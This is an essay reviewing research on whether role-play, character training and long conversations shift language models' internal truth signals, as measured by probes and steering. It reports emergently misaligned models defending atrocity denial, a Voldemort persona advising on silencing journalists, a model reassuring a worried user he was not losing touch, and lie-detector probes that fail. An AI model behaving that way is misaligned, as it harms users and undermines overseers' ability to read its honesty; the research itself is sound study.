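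In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) developed the most training-intensive method for personalities such as "sarcastic" and "loving". They begin with about ten first-person statements describing the character. A stronger model answers many prompts while following these statements, and the model in training is trained to favour those answers over its own, without any instruction to play a part. It then writes about its own character and holds conversations with itself, and is trained on 12,000 of the resulting texts. Maiya and colleagues found that these characters were harder to break than characters set by a system prompt. A system prompt works as a frame because it marks the answers as Darwin's, and character training is meant to make such a prompt unnecessary.

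For contrast, Sturgeon's team also studied emergent misalignment. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes this as broad misconduct that follows from training a model to behave badly at one narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Here the task was giving harmful medical advice. After this training, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of a set of open-ended questions, up from none. The researchers then tested it on false claims in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial and praise for dictators to harmless mistakes such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany".

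### Measuring how far a claim has moved

Raw probe scores are hard to compare between models, because training can shift the scores of all statements at once. To compare the misaligned models with the originals, Sturgeon's team put each model's scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here s is a statement's raw score, F is the model's average score for false statements, and T is its average for true ones. The average false statement therefore gets 0 and the average true statement gets 1. If F is −4 and T is 2, a claim with a raw score of −1 gets 0.5. If training moves a claim from −4 to −2.5 and leaves both averages unchanged, its "lift" is 0.25, a quarter of the way from the false average to the true one.

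Two behavioural tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. Sturgeon's team adapted them from a study of false facts that researchers had trained into models. In the challenge test, the experimenters write the false claim into the model's side of the conversation, as though the model had just made it. The user then objects, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges whether the model defends the claim, retracts it or hedges. In the reasoning test, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. After a statement about the aether, for instance, the user could ask whether light would cross an empty space. The judge decides whether the answer is consistent with the claim being true.

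### What role-play changed, and what deeper training changed

The main results for Llama were as follows.

| Training | What the probe measured | Change on the 0–1 scale | Layer | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Lift of era-believed falsehoods | 0.05 | Not stated | 14% |
| Character training | Extra lift of era-believed over era-false | 0.12 and 0.20 | 30 and 56 | 62% |
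| Emergent misalignment | Lift of Holocaust denial and similar claims, and of praise for dictators | 0.28 | 56 | 56% |

The fine-tuned characters also reasoned from their false beliefs less often than the misaligned model did (36% compared with 82%). Persona fine-tuning gave similar results on Qwen, which defended 18% of claims and used 28% in its reasoning.

Persona fine-tuning also left the truth direction almost unchanged. When the researchers trained new probes on the fine-tuned models, the new directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the old one, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.58 for the misaligned Llama. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a model already contains something like a Darwin, which fine-tuning merely selects, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes how the model relates to facts. They haven't shown this mechanism,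 but it would explain why fine-tuning can produce such convincing characters with so little change in the probe.

The misaligned model had far more training than the characters, which could have explained the difference. So the researchers trained a model to be Ada Lovelace on 7,049 examples, the same number as the misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended 3% of her false beliefs, compared with 46% for the misaligned model. The lift for her beliefs at layer 56 was 0.17, well below the misaligned model's 0.44 but not negligible. The results therefore support the claim that the model readily abandons a role's mistakes more strongly than the claim that a role leaves the truth signal unchanged.

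Character training is harder to reconcile with the view. Models that went through it defended more of their false beliefs than the misaligned model did. Sturgeon and colleagues found that these models almost never defended matched claims that the character would have rejected, so they weren't just defending every claim. Their scores for true claims that the character's era rejected also fell, which didn't happen after persona fine-tuning.

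The size of the probe result for character training depends a good deal on the method. At layer 56, probes retrained on each new model gave 0.20, while the original model's probe gave 0.04. Sturgeon's team traced much of this difference to where the probe's 0 and 1 points lay. When they kept the original truth direction but recalculated those points for the new models, the result rose to 0.39. All three figures are positive, so character training probably moves the truth signal towards the character's beliefs, but we shouldn't rely on any particular number.

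A defender of the view could answer that a character trained to be the model's default is no longer a role, because nothing marks its claims as pretence. I think this reply is fair, but it limits the view to roles whose claims are still marked as pretence. It also means that we can't tell from fluent in-character speech which sort of training a model has had.

The comparison with emergent misalignment also has a weakness, because the lift of 0.28 covers only claims about historical atrocities and the people responsible for them, while the 56% and 82% figures pool all 13 categories. The misaligned models often defended harmless mistakes too, although the probe scores for those mistakes had moved by only about 0.01 on Llama. A model can evidently defend a claim that its truth signal still classes as false. Sturgeon's team therefore treat the challenge test as a measure of a model's commitment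 to what it has already asserted, which is not necessarily belief.

### Backing down in character

When challenged, the model often retracts a claim while remaining in character, so the low defence rates can't be explained entirely by the model dropping its role and correcting the mistake as the ordinary assistant. In an example from Sturgeon's team, the fine-tuned Darwin states that the aether pervades all of space. When the user objects, he replies, still in character, "I confess I am no physicist", and says he should not have spoken with such certainty.

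Sturgeon's team conclude that the model can stay in a role without trying to preserve the character's false beliefs. On this reading, the model's knowledge of modern physics has changed what it has Darwin insist on. Huemer and colleagues would call this import, and we would expect it if the model kept its own assessment of what is true while playing the role.

Darwin may instead have backed down because of the personality he was given. The prompt that produced his training answers described him as "Modest, hedging on speculation" and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. A model imitating such a man well would back down about physics whatever it knew about the aether. One way to test this explanation would be to measure how often the same Darwin backs down about natural selection, which he also believed and which is true. Modesty can't explain the whole result, since the characters included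 Machiavelli and Nixon, but the defence rate varied a lot between characters, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points around the average of 14%.

The user's objection is also addressed to Darwin, so the reply isn't a sincere answer. The reasoning test has the same problem, because a model that reasons from the aether 36% of the time while playing a Victorian may only be playing him well. These tests show how firmly a character holds a claim during the role-play, but not what the model would say after the user ended it.

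*Personascope*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, provides further evidence that adopting a character can mainly change how a model talks. It measured how fully models adopt a character and how much their conduct changes as a result. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort however the researchers induced the character. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it refused to help if the character came from biographical examples, but gave advice if it came from a system prompt. In another test, GPT-4o very fully adopted a mystical persona called Spiral, yet refused all 40 harmful requests. These results concern values rather than facts, so they support the view only by analogy.

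*Personascope* also shows that asking a model to drop a role doesn't always end it. In one test, the experimenters asked the model to step out of any character it had been playing and say who it really was, and one of the replies was "I am Lord Voldemort". On GPT-4.1, characters from a two-sentence system prompt held their identity at least as well as fine-tuned ones, so how firmly a model stays in a role doesn't depend only on whether it was trained to play it.

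### False beliefs that suit the character

The view in its simplest form predicts that a role won't affect the truth signal at all. That isn't quite what happened. Most scores fell when the model took on a character, but scores for era-believed falsehoods fell less than scores for the matched era-false ones. Sturgeon's team call the difference the protection gap:

protection gap = change for era-believed claims − change for era-false claims

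These are the average changes in raw score on Llama at layer 30. They are not on the 0–1 scale.

| Statements | System prompt | 32 biographical facts | Persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple truths | −2.38 | −3.26 | −2.55 |
| Era-false | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |
| Era-believed | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| Protection gap | +0.97 | +0.88 | +1.60 |

At layer 56 the gaps were +0.86, +0.46 and +0.93, and the gap with character training was +0.56. Nearly all 15 characters showed a gap under every method, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

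The gap might mean that the model shifts slightly towards the character's beliefs. But a probe that partly measures how well a statement fits its context would produce the same gap, because the aether fits into a conversation with Darwin better than a Sun that orbits the Earth does. Sturgeon's team tried to rule this out by training a separate probe to tell era-believed from era-false claims. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is only slightly reassuring, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

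A more informative check replaced the biographical facts with similar material. On Llama, neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica gave a gap of about +0.35. Facts about a mixture of the other historical characters gave +0.67, three-quarters of the +0.88 produced by the right character's facts. Much of the effect on Llama therefore seems to come from talking like somebody from the past, and only a smaller part from being Darwin. On Qwen, only the right character's facts produced a gap.

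Sturgeon's team emphasise that the probe still classes era-believed claims as false after persona fine-tuning, with an average score of −1.44 on a scale where anything below zero counts as false. But the simple truths also fell, by an average of 2.55, so a truth that started at a typical +2.0 would end at −0.55 and count as false too. A claim's position relative to zero therefore means little once the model is in character. The calibrated scale avoids this problem, so the lift of 0.05 on that scale is better evidence for the view than the negative raw scores.

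Even so, the protection gap doesn't appear on every measurement. When the researchers retrained the probe on the fine-tuned models and read it at layer 56, the calibrated gap for persona fine-tuning was −0.03. A small effect whose sign depends on the choice of probe is weak evidence for or against the view.

### How far to trust the probe

The probe was trained on plain statements, but the role-play used a chat format with markers showing who is speaking. Sturgeon's team checked whether the probe still ranked true statements above false ones in that format. On Llama, it did at deeper layers but performed at chance at shallower ones, including layer 30. This casts doubt on the layer-30 figures in particular and makes the layer-56 figures safer to use.

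It may also help explain why the two kinds of evidence agree only loosely. Among 1,800 era-believed statements, the fine-tuned characters were more likely to defend those with higher probe scores at layer 30, but the correlation was only 0.21, so differences in probe score account for about 4% of the variation in which claims the characters defended. The true connection could be stronger if the probe is inaccurate at that layer. But a low score is very weak evidence that a character will retract a particular claim, and we can't conclude that Darwin gave up the aether because the model represented it as false.

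Another problem, besides the general doubt that probes may track likelihood, is that Sturgeon's team put the test statements in the user's turns. The probe therefore recorded how a model playing Darwin processes someone else's remark about the aether, which the model might not have made itself.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoided this by using falsehoods that the models had produced in character. They had Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They then compared each character's false answer with the true answer that the ordinary assistant gave to the same question. They call the position that the assistant consistently takes, when it has no incentive to lie, its "default belief".

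Comparing a conspiracy theorist's answers with an assistant's is too easy a test, because a probe could pass it just by detecting which system prompt was used. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the same prompt, such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist." The true answer then breaks character, so a probe that responds to obedience, or to how expected an answer is, should label the false answer as true.

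Several earlier probes did, including one that reads the model's activations after asking it "Did you lie?" Its AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one, fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Guessing gives 0.5. A truth probe trained on plain statements, like the one Sturgeon's team used, scored only 0.63 with separate prompts and 0.61 with a shared one.

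Von Klinski's team then trained their own probe on elementary facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, all in chat format. Some examples told the model to give the wrong answer, so that the probe couldn't learn to label an answer true just because it followed instructions. The training data included no flat-earther or medieval physician characters. The probe scored 0.98 with separate prompts and 0.976 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

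This is probably the best evidence for the view. Even when Llama is set up to play someone who denies the Moon landings, its activations separate what the assistant would call true from what the character would. Because the better probe detected a signal that the plain-statement probe mostly missed, some of the apparent effects of role-play on the model's assessment of truth may be due to faults in the probes.

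The result doesn't show that the signal is unaffected. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if a role shrank the difference between true and false answers to a tenth of its usual size, the probe could still rank them perfectly. The result also doesn't show that the model uses the signal when it decides what to say. The probe did worst on fictional characters, whose worlds have their own facts. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions, but they point out that models often drift into such characters over long conversations, where the signal may be less reliable.

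## The view that a conversation changes what a model represents as true

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tracked the truth signal through whole conversations, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. By the end of some conversations, their probe scored false answers about the topic as truer than the correct ones. Sturgeon and colleagues later found a much smaller shift when they only prompted a model to play a character. If the probe in the conversation experiments detects what Gemma treats as true, a conversation can change that as well as what Gemma writes.

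### The margin score

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions, then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. "Yes" was correct as often as "no", so a probe couldn't do well just by favouring one of the words. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any conversation. Topic questions concern the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red.)

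The researchers trained a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. For each question they compared the probe's scores at the answers "Yes" and "No", and the margin score adds up these differences over a set of questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here q is a question, a⁺ is its factual answer, a⁻ is its non-factual answer, and φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability. Suppose the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound. That question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3 instead. If the margin for a set of questions is negative, the signal has reversed overall.

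Subtraction cancels anything that raises or lowers both scores equally. This helped in a conversation about consciousness, where the scores of all answers drifted towards "false" while right and wrong answers also swapped order. The size of a margin is harder to interpret than its sign, because a longer list of questions gives a larger total and a few big reversals can outweigh many small differences in the right direction.

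### Opposite day

In the first experiment, a short game, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. In the scripted reply, the model played along by saying that today was "not opposite day". Two examples followed, and in one, the model agreed that the Earth is larger than the sun. After the announcement alone, the probe separated true from false answers much less well, and after the examples it reversed the two. A probe trained to tell ethical from unethical answers also reversed.

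Lampinen's team suspected that their probe had learned to detect which answer was appropriate to give. In ordinary conversations the appropriate answer is the true one, because post-training rewards true answers, but on opposite day it is the false one. The probe's result is therefore not enough to conclude that Gemma had come to represent the Earth as larger than the sun.

Later work by von Klinski and colleagues shows that a probe can fail badly in this way. They asked for the value of 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets, then compared the correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a false answer in the requested format, "[11]". On Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on plain true and false statements scored an AUROC of 0.05 on such pairs, so it nearly always ranked the false answer higher.

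Lampinen's team therefore trained a more robust probe. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to its training examples and still labelled the factually correct answers as true. To do well on these examples, the probe had to find a feature that tracked the truth whether or not the game was on. They used this probe in all the later main experiments.

### Conversations that reverse the signal

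One test used part of a conversation from *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024), which examines two long exchanges in which a suitably prompted model discusses matters such as its own possible consciousness. The researchers running the tests wanted a case where the right answers were less open to dispute than they are for consciousness, so another test used a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed centres of energy in the body, and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers inserted the text as though it had, changing the model's name where necessary.

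In both cases the margin for topic questions became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers changed similarly. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
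| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The best argument for the view is that the probe still worked on generic questions. At the same point in the conversation, it correctly ranked the answers to a physics question about sound in space but reversed the ranking of answers about chakras. We would expect this if the conversation had changed what the model represented as true about chakras but not about other subjects. If the conversation had broken the probe, or reversed the truth direction for everything, the probe should have ranked the physics answers incorrectly too.

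The contrast is slightly less clear than it looks. The researchers chose which layer to probe partly by how well it handled generic questions after these conversations, which favours finding that generic questions are handled steadily. However, they generally found much the same pattern from about a third of the way through the model onward. They also counted questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?", as generic, and Gemma got many more of these wrong after playing a god.

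The researchers also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a truth direction without labels by looking for one that gives consistent signals on the two answers to each question. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of the generic questions correctly when tested without a long conversation. After the long conversations, many of those runs did worse than chance even on generic questions. A conversation can therefore disrupt a probing method on both topic and generic questions, and the clear difference between the two depends on having a good probe.

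These tests also do nothing to end the pretense. The question "Do you experience qualia?" is just the next message in a conversation where "Gemma" has been claiming to have experiences, so the answer isn't clearly sincere. The change in the activations therefore isn't clearly a case of pretended content leaking into sincere answers.

### Why the change looks like role-play

Lampinen's team think Gemma's representations changed to fit the role it was playing at the time. They don't conclude that it came to believe it was conscious or divine. Murray Shanahan, who worked on both the published consciousness conversation and these experiments, had argued in 2023 that role-play is the best way to understand what such models do.

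Their most telling evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming that they are conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin began to swing back and forth depending on which side Gemma was taking. If the model had been weighing the arguments, the margin might have moved gradually towards the better ones or shown less certainty, but it is hard to see why it would reverse each time the speaker changed.

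A single further exchange also partly undid the shift. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message telling the model that it had been "undergoing evaluation" and asking it to report anything problematic in its replies. The scripted response criticised the earlier replies and gave examples. After this exchange, the topic margin moved a long way back towards the correct answers but did not become positive. This incomplete recovery is perhaps the closest thing to leakage in these experiments, because it followed a response that disowned the claims. However, the result comes from only one conversation. The generic margin also unexpectedly got worse after the same exchange, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of the generic questions correctly.

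The researchers also ran the consciousness conversation live, repeating the user's messages as closely as they could and letting Gemma write its own replies. The topic margin reversed much as it had with the script. Lampinen's team count this as evidence for role-play, since the effect occurs whether or not the model writes the replies itself. I think this is weaker evidence than the argument between the two copies, because a model persuaded by what it read would also respond to both versions alike.

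The role-play reading has some independent support. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of models playing many characters. As Anthropic summarises the result, the characters differed most along a direction that measured how much they resembled the trained assistant, with consultants and analysts near one end and ghosts and hermits near the other. Models were especially likely to move away from the assistant end when users pressed them to reflect on whether they were conscious. In one such conversation, Qwen 3 32B eventually told a user whose family was worried about them that they weren't losing touch with reality. When the researchers limited how far the activations could move along this direction, the model hedged instead.

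A conversation about consciousness therefore seems well suited to pushing a model out of its usual role. If the truth signal changes because the role changes, applying the same limit during Lampinen's conversations should keep the topic margin positive. If the margin still became negative, that would suggest the claims in the conversation affected the signal without changing the role.

On the role-play reading, the truth signal still changes within the conversation. The reading only denies that the model's underlying knowledge has changed.

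### Telling a story instead of playing a role

The effect was far smaller when the same model appeared to have written a story. Lampinen's team had Google's Gemini 2.5 write two science-fiction stories, then edited each into a conversation in which the user asks for a story and "Gemma" supplies it. The story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed Gemma's representations of the answers to questions about that civilisation. The other story, about a language model also called Gemma that becomes conscious, shifted the model's representations somewhat more, but still much less than the earlier conversations had.

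This is the most important result on whether models keep fiction apart from what they treat as true, and it is mostly reassuring. The conversations and the second story share a subject, but the signal changed much more when the model seemed to have claimed to be conscious than when it had written about a conscious character. Lampinen's team suggest that the stories had less effect because they were more explicitly pretence than the conversations were.

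However, the stories and conversations also differ in other ways. A story is one long reply, whereas the conversations go on for several turns, with the user responding to what the model says. The narrator of a story also isn't the assistant, so who is speaking might matter more than an explicit frame. A useful experiment would compare the margins when the same claims about consciousness appear in a story, an announced role-play and an apparently sincere conversation, all of equal length.

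We also can't tell why the story about the conscious model had more effect than the one about the sun. The shared name may have led Gemma to treat the hero's experiences as its own. The signal may also have been easier to change because whether a language model could be conscious is much less settled than whether anything lives in the sun. Changing only the hero's name would separate these explanations.

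Human readers mostly pick up plausible errors that a character mentions in passing. A civilisation inside the sun is wildly implausible and is the whole point of the story, so it would be unfair to conclude that Gemma does better than human readers. Lampinen's experiments don't show whether a model would have picked up a minor error about the sun's diameter from the same story.

### Model size and other models

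Larger models changed more. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 showed the same reversals as the largest version, though somewhat more weakly, while the 4-billion-weight version showed little reliable change. The smallest model may have been worse at using a long conversation. If so, its steadiness doesn't show that it was better at quarantining pretended content.

Lampinen's team say that the changes occur in different model families, but outside Gemma they tested only opposite day. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal, with noisier results. They couldn't use Qwen for the longer conversations because it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right to begin with, close to the 50% expected from guessing. No direct replication of the conversation experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the central finding still depends on one family of models and a handful of conversations.

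### Whether the signal affects the answers

The main experiments read the activations after the answer was in place, so they can't show that the truth signal caused Gemma to give it. Gemma got every chakras question wrong once the margin had reversed, which fits a causal link, but the conversation could also have changed the margin and Gemma's answers independently.

The researchers also changed some activations directly, a technique called steering. This time they used activations from the token just before the answer to find a direction that predicted whether Gemma would answer "Yes" or "No". They then pushed Gemma's activations along that direction. Without a prior conversation, this made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely. On the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect before and after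 the conversation.

This shows that a conversation can change what an intervention does, which matters to anyone trying to make models truthful by steering them. It doesn't show whether the reversed signal produced the wrong answers, because the steering used a different direction at a different point in the text. The mechanism behind the reversals is also unknown. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, and add that asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing.

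### Evidence from later experiments

Other work from 2026 gives the view some indirect support. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) describes an experiment by Sarkar and colleagues in which two language models collaborated in a dialogue. An assertion by one model could shift the other's linear representation of whether a claim was true. Such an assertion is closer to a user's assertion than to fiction. Lampinen's team also cite work by Geng and colleagues suggesting that the beliefs models express can change as context accumulates.

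Tran's own experiments suggest that a probe's score can change during a conversation even if what the model represents as true does not. He trained a probe to tell correct from incorrect first answers to short factual questions, then left it unchanged for later turns. When a user simply asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again and it repeated a wrong answer, the score for that answer rose on 79 of 80 questions, even though it was still wrong. The score also rose when the model switched to a correct answer that the user had supplied, so Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps. Results on Llama-3-8B partly supported this, but on four other models the pattern didn't hold for questions the probe hadn't seen.

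Something similar could have happened in Lampinen's conversations, where the model appears to adopt a position and build on it. The probe might score "Yes, I experience qualia" highly because it is the answer the model has adopted. The opposite-day training reduces this risk somewhat, since it trained the probe to give low scores to false answers that followed the game's rules. But in that game the model has only been told to give false answers, and has not defended them over several turns.

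The most direct challenge to this view comes from von Klinski's team, who tested Gemma 3 27B as well as Llama. Their best probe, like Lampinen's, was trained on examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly. When true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, the probe still averaged an AUROC of 0.90 on Gemma. It reached 0.99 for the conspiracy theorist but 0.69 for a wizard from the world of *Harry Potter*. Even a one-sentence role can evidently weaken the signal when it comes with a well-documented fictional world, but for most of these characters the probe still generally scored true answers above false ones.

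A small open model also kept representing a false fact in its prompt as false. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they point towards, and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. The count for ordinary Qwen3-8B was well above its usual level when the model processed text that treated the false fact as true. This is good evidence that putting a claim in the context isn't enough to make a model represent it as true. But it is a poor test of Lampinen's result, because Qwen3-8B hadn't itself argued for the claim and is smaller than either version of Gemma that showed the reversal.

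Length alone probably doesn't explain the reversals either. In another of von Klinski's tests, the model appears to play 16 rounds of a quiz that awards points for false answers, and gives false answers in nearly all of them. After those rounds, a false answer to the next question is far more likely than a true one. Still, the team's probe ranked every true answer above every false one on Gemma 3 27B, and even a probe trained on plain statements scored 0.96. The quiz printed the correct answer beside each question and told the model whenever it had answered incorrectly, which made the test easier than opposite day. In the chakras conversation, nothing marked the false claims as false until the model criticised them at the end, and the signal began to recover only then.

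## The view that a model has no assessment of truth outside a role

A role or a conversation can change a model's own assessment of truth only if the model has one. On the most radical view, it doesn't, because the helpful assistant is one more character that the model plays. "The model's own assessment" would then just mean what the assistant believes.

### Role-play all the way down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from the fact that pre-training teaches a model only to predict the next token. A developer can turn such a model into a chatbot by putting a short script before the conversation that describes a knowledgeable assistant and gives sample dialogue. The user's question becomes the next line, and the model continues with whatever such an assistant would probably say. When a user asks for the capital of France, the model writes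 "Paris" because that answer keeps it in character.

The account also covers some mistakes. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup might say that France, the 2018 winners, are the world champions. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model literally believes this. They say it is playing someone who tries to tell the truth but whose knowledge predates Argentina's win.

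Shanahan's team use the game of twenty questions to explain why they think a model, unlike a human actor, has no opinions of its own behind the part it plays. A user has a chatbot think of an object, asks it some yes/no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never settled on one. Shanahan's team think roles work the same way. Many characters fit a conversation at any moment, each reply narrows the range, and there is no "true authentic voice" behind them.

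The game shows that a model can answer as though it had a hidden commitment when it has none. But factual answers often stay the same. A chatbot asked for the capital of France will name Paris however many times the user regenerates the reply. Shanahan and colleagues propose regenerating replies to distinguish made-up answers, which vary, from mistakes in "good faith", which don't. The comparison with twenty questions is therefore weakest for well-known facts, which matter most here.

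### The assistant as one more character

Shanahan's team wrote mainly about models before post-training, and said it was unclear how well the idea would apply afterwards. Marks and colleagues extend it to post-trained assistants. They describe a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to distinguish what Linda believes from what David knows. Pre-training on text by and about many people therefore teaches a model to simulate whoever is speaking. Post-training then determines what the assistant is like, because each reply that developers reward is evidence about the sort of character who would give it.

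This would explain an odd result that Marks and colleagues mention. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Training had apparently made the assistant more like someone from the nineteenth century, and its answer about the states changed accordingly.

Marks's team also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue formatting. The model treated the words as part of a computer file and completed the file instead of writing a poem. This suggests a strong argument for the radical view. We have taken a model's own assessment to be what it would treat as true without the frame. But a model normally answers a question only because the chat format has already introduced the assistant. If we remove that format as well, there may be nothing left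 whose assessment we could ask for.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, likewise argue that researchers can't use a prompt to get outside the "language game" and find out what a model really thinks. They add that economists and psychologists have the same problem with people, whose answers also depend on how they are asked. The argument therefore shows that an assessment independent of context would be hard to observe, not that none exists.

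### The sun story on this reading

In the conversation about life in the sun, the model first predicts what a narrator would write about cities behind magnetic shields. When the user asks whether anything could really live there, the model predicts what the assistant would say. The assistant knows physics and has just written fiction on request, so it says no. On this view, quarantine means switching to the right character, and leakage occurs when the narrator's content appears in the assistant's answers.

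The chance of a "yes" depends on which characters might be speaking:

P(yes) = Σ P(character | conversation) × P(yes | character)

In the earlier example, the model said that life in the sun was possible in 2 of 100 fresh conversations and in 14 of 100 after the story. Suppose that the assistant character says yes 2% of the time and that a character still inside the story always says yes. If the story raises the chance of getting the second character from zero to about 12%, the model will say yes about 14% of the time (0.12 × 100% + 0.88 × 2%). The story would then shift sincere answers by 12 points without changing either character's view.

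An experimenter could look for this by reading the 14 answers. If the wrong character is speaking, most of them should be confident and ready to describe the shields. If the assistant's own view has shifted, more of them should be hedged, such as "extremely unlikely, but who knows". However, a defender of the radical view could explain the hedged answers by saying that the model is playing a slightly credulous assistant. If defenders can add a character to suit every result, their view predicts very little. Berger and Dung (2026) complain in *Mask or Mind?* that it is often unclear what role-play views predict.

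Berger and Dung also describe an argument by Summerfield and colleagues that it makes no sense to say a model is pretending, because there is no underlying agent to pretend. A child who talks into a banana as if it were a phone still believes that it is a banana. On the radical view, nothing in the model corresponds to the child. In Nichols and Stich's terms, the model would have a Possible World Box but no Belief Box, so it would have no beliefs to keep separate from the story.

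### What a truth probe might be detecting

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that truth probes detect truth, though the probes seem to offer a way to find a model's assessment of truth apart from the characters it plays. Their probes, like the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues, did badly on sentences containing "not". On Meta's LLaMA 30B, accuracy on scientific statements fell from about 82% to between 37% and 41% when the statements were negated. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%.

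Later probes handle negation better, but Levinstein and Herrmann raise another objection that would apply even to a probe with a perfect score. Researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label with confidence, and the true ones are nearly always widely accepted too. A probe that had learned to detect "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks" would therefore score as well as one that detected truth. To tell these properties apart, researchers would need truths that few people believe, which are the hardest to label. Levinstein and Herrmann also list "believed by person X" as a property the probe might detect, and on the radical view X could be the assistant.

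A probe might also extract information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to having an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. His niece can make good forecasts by reversing his tips, but he doesn't believe those forecasts.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model that learns only to predict text can develop a truth signal because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

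They tested the idea by training tiny models on pairs of facts. In a proportion ρ of the pairs both facts were correct, and in the rest both were random. If there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of pair it is reduces the average uncertainty about the second fact by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit when half the pairs are true but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models developed a truth direction. They memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples, and the truth direction appeared much later, after about 7,500. It never appeared when every pair was true.

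Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, also behaved roughly as the proposal predicts. It was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a fact correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones.

The evidence that ordinary text has this pattern is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, pairs of events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so the death in "Nobody died" is labelled false even though the sentence may be true. The result shows that denials cluster together, but it is weak evidence about false statements.

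If the proposal is right, it partly supports the radical view, because the truth signal would have developed to help predict what an author will say next. But it also suggests a good reply to that view. The tiny models had no assistant and no post-training, so their truth signal can't have been an assistant's opinion. To register a statement as false, they had to compare it with a fact they had memorised, whichever kind of pair they were processing.

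Ravfogel and colleagues count the most frequent answer in the training data as "true", so this shared store of facts might contain what people commonly write rather than what is true, as Levinstein and Herrmann feared. Even then, it would not belong to any one character. The signal also seems to affect what a model writes, whereas the niece's forecasts have no effect on her uncle. When Ravfogel's team pushed Llama's activations in the "true" direction, correct completions tended to become more likely, even after false sentences.

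### Knowledge that doesn't belong to a character

Marks and colleagues themselves rely on something like this shared store. In their example, a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, and the story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known any better. When an assistant miscounts the r's in "strawberry", they think it is probably because the underlying model doesn't know the number. This distinction between deliberate error and ignorance makes sense only if the model can know or fail to know things apart from its characters. They also say they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains, so the radical view goes well beyond theirs.

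An author usually has to know the truth to write a convincing flat-earther. This may be why von Klinski's team could still detect a truth signal while Llama was playing people who deny basic facts. Someone who thinks a model has no assessment of truth outside a role could reply that the team used the assistant's usual answers as the standard of truth, so the probe merely detected a disagreement between two characters. But then the assistant would be an unusual character, because the model must still represent its judgment while another character is speaking.

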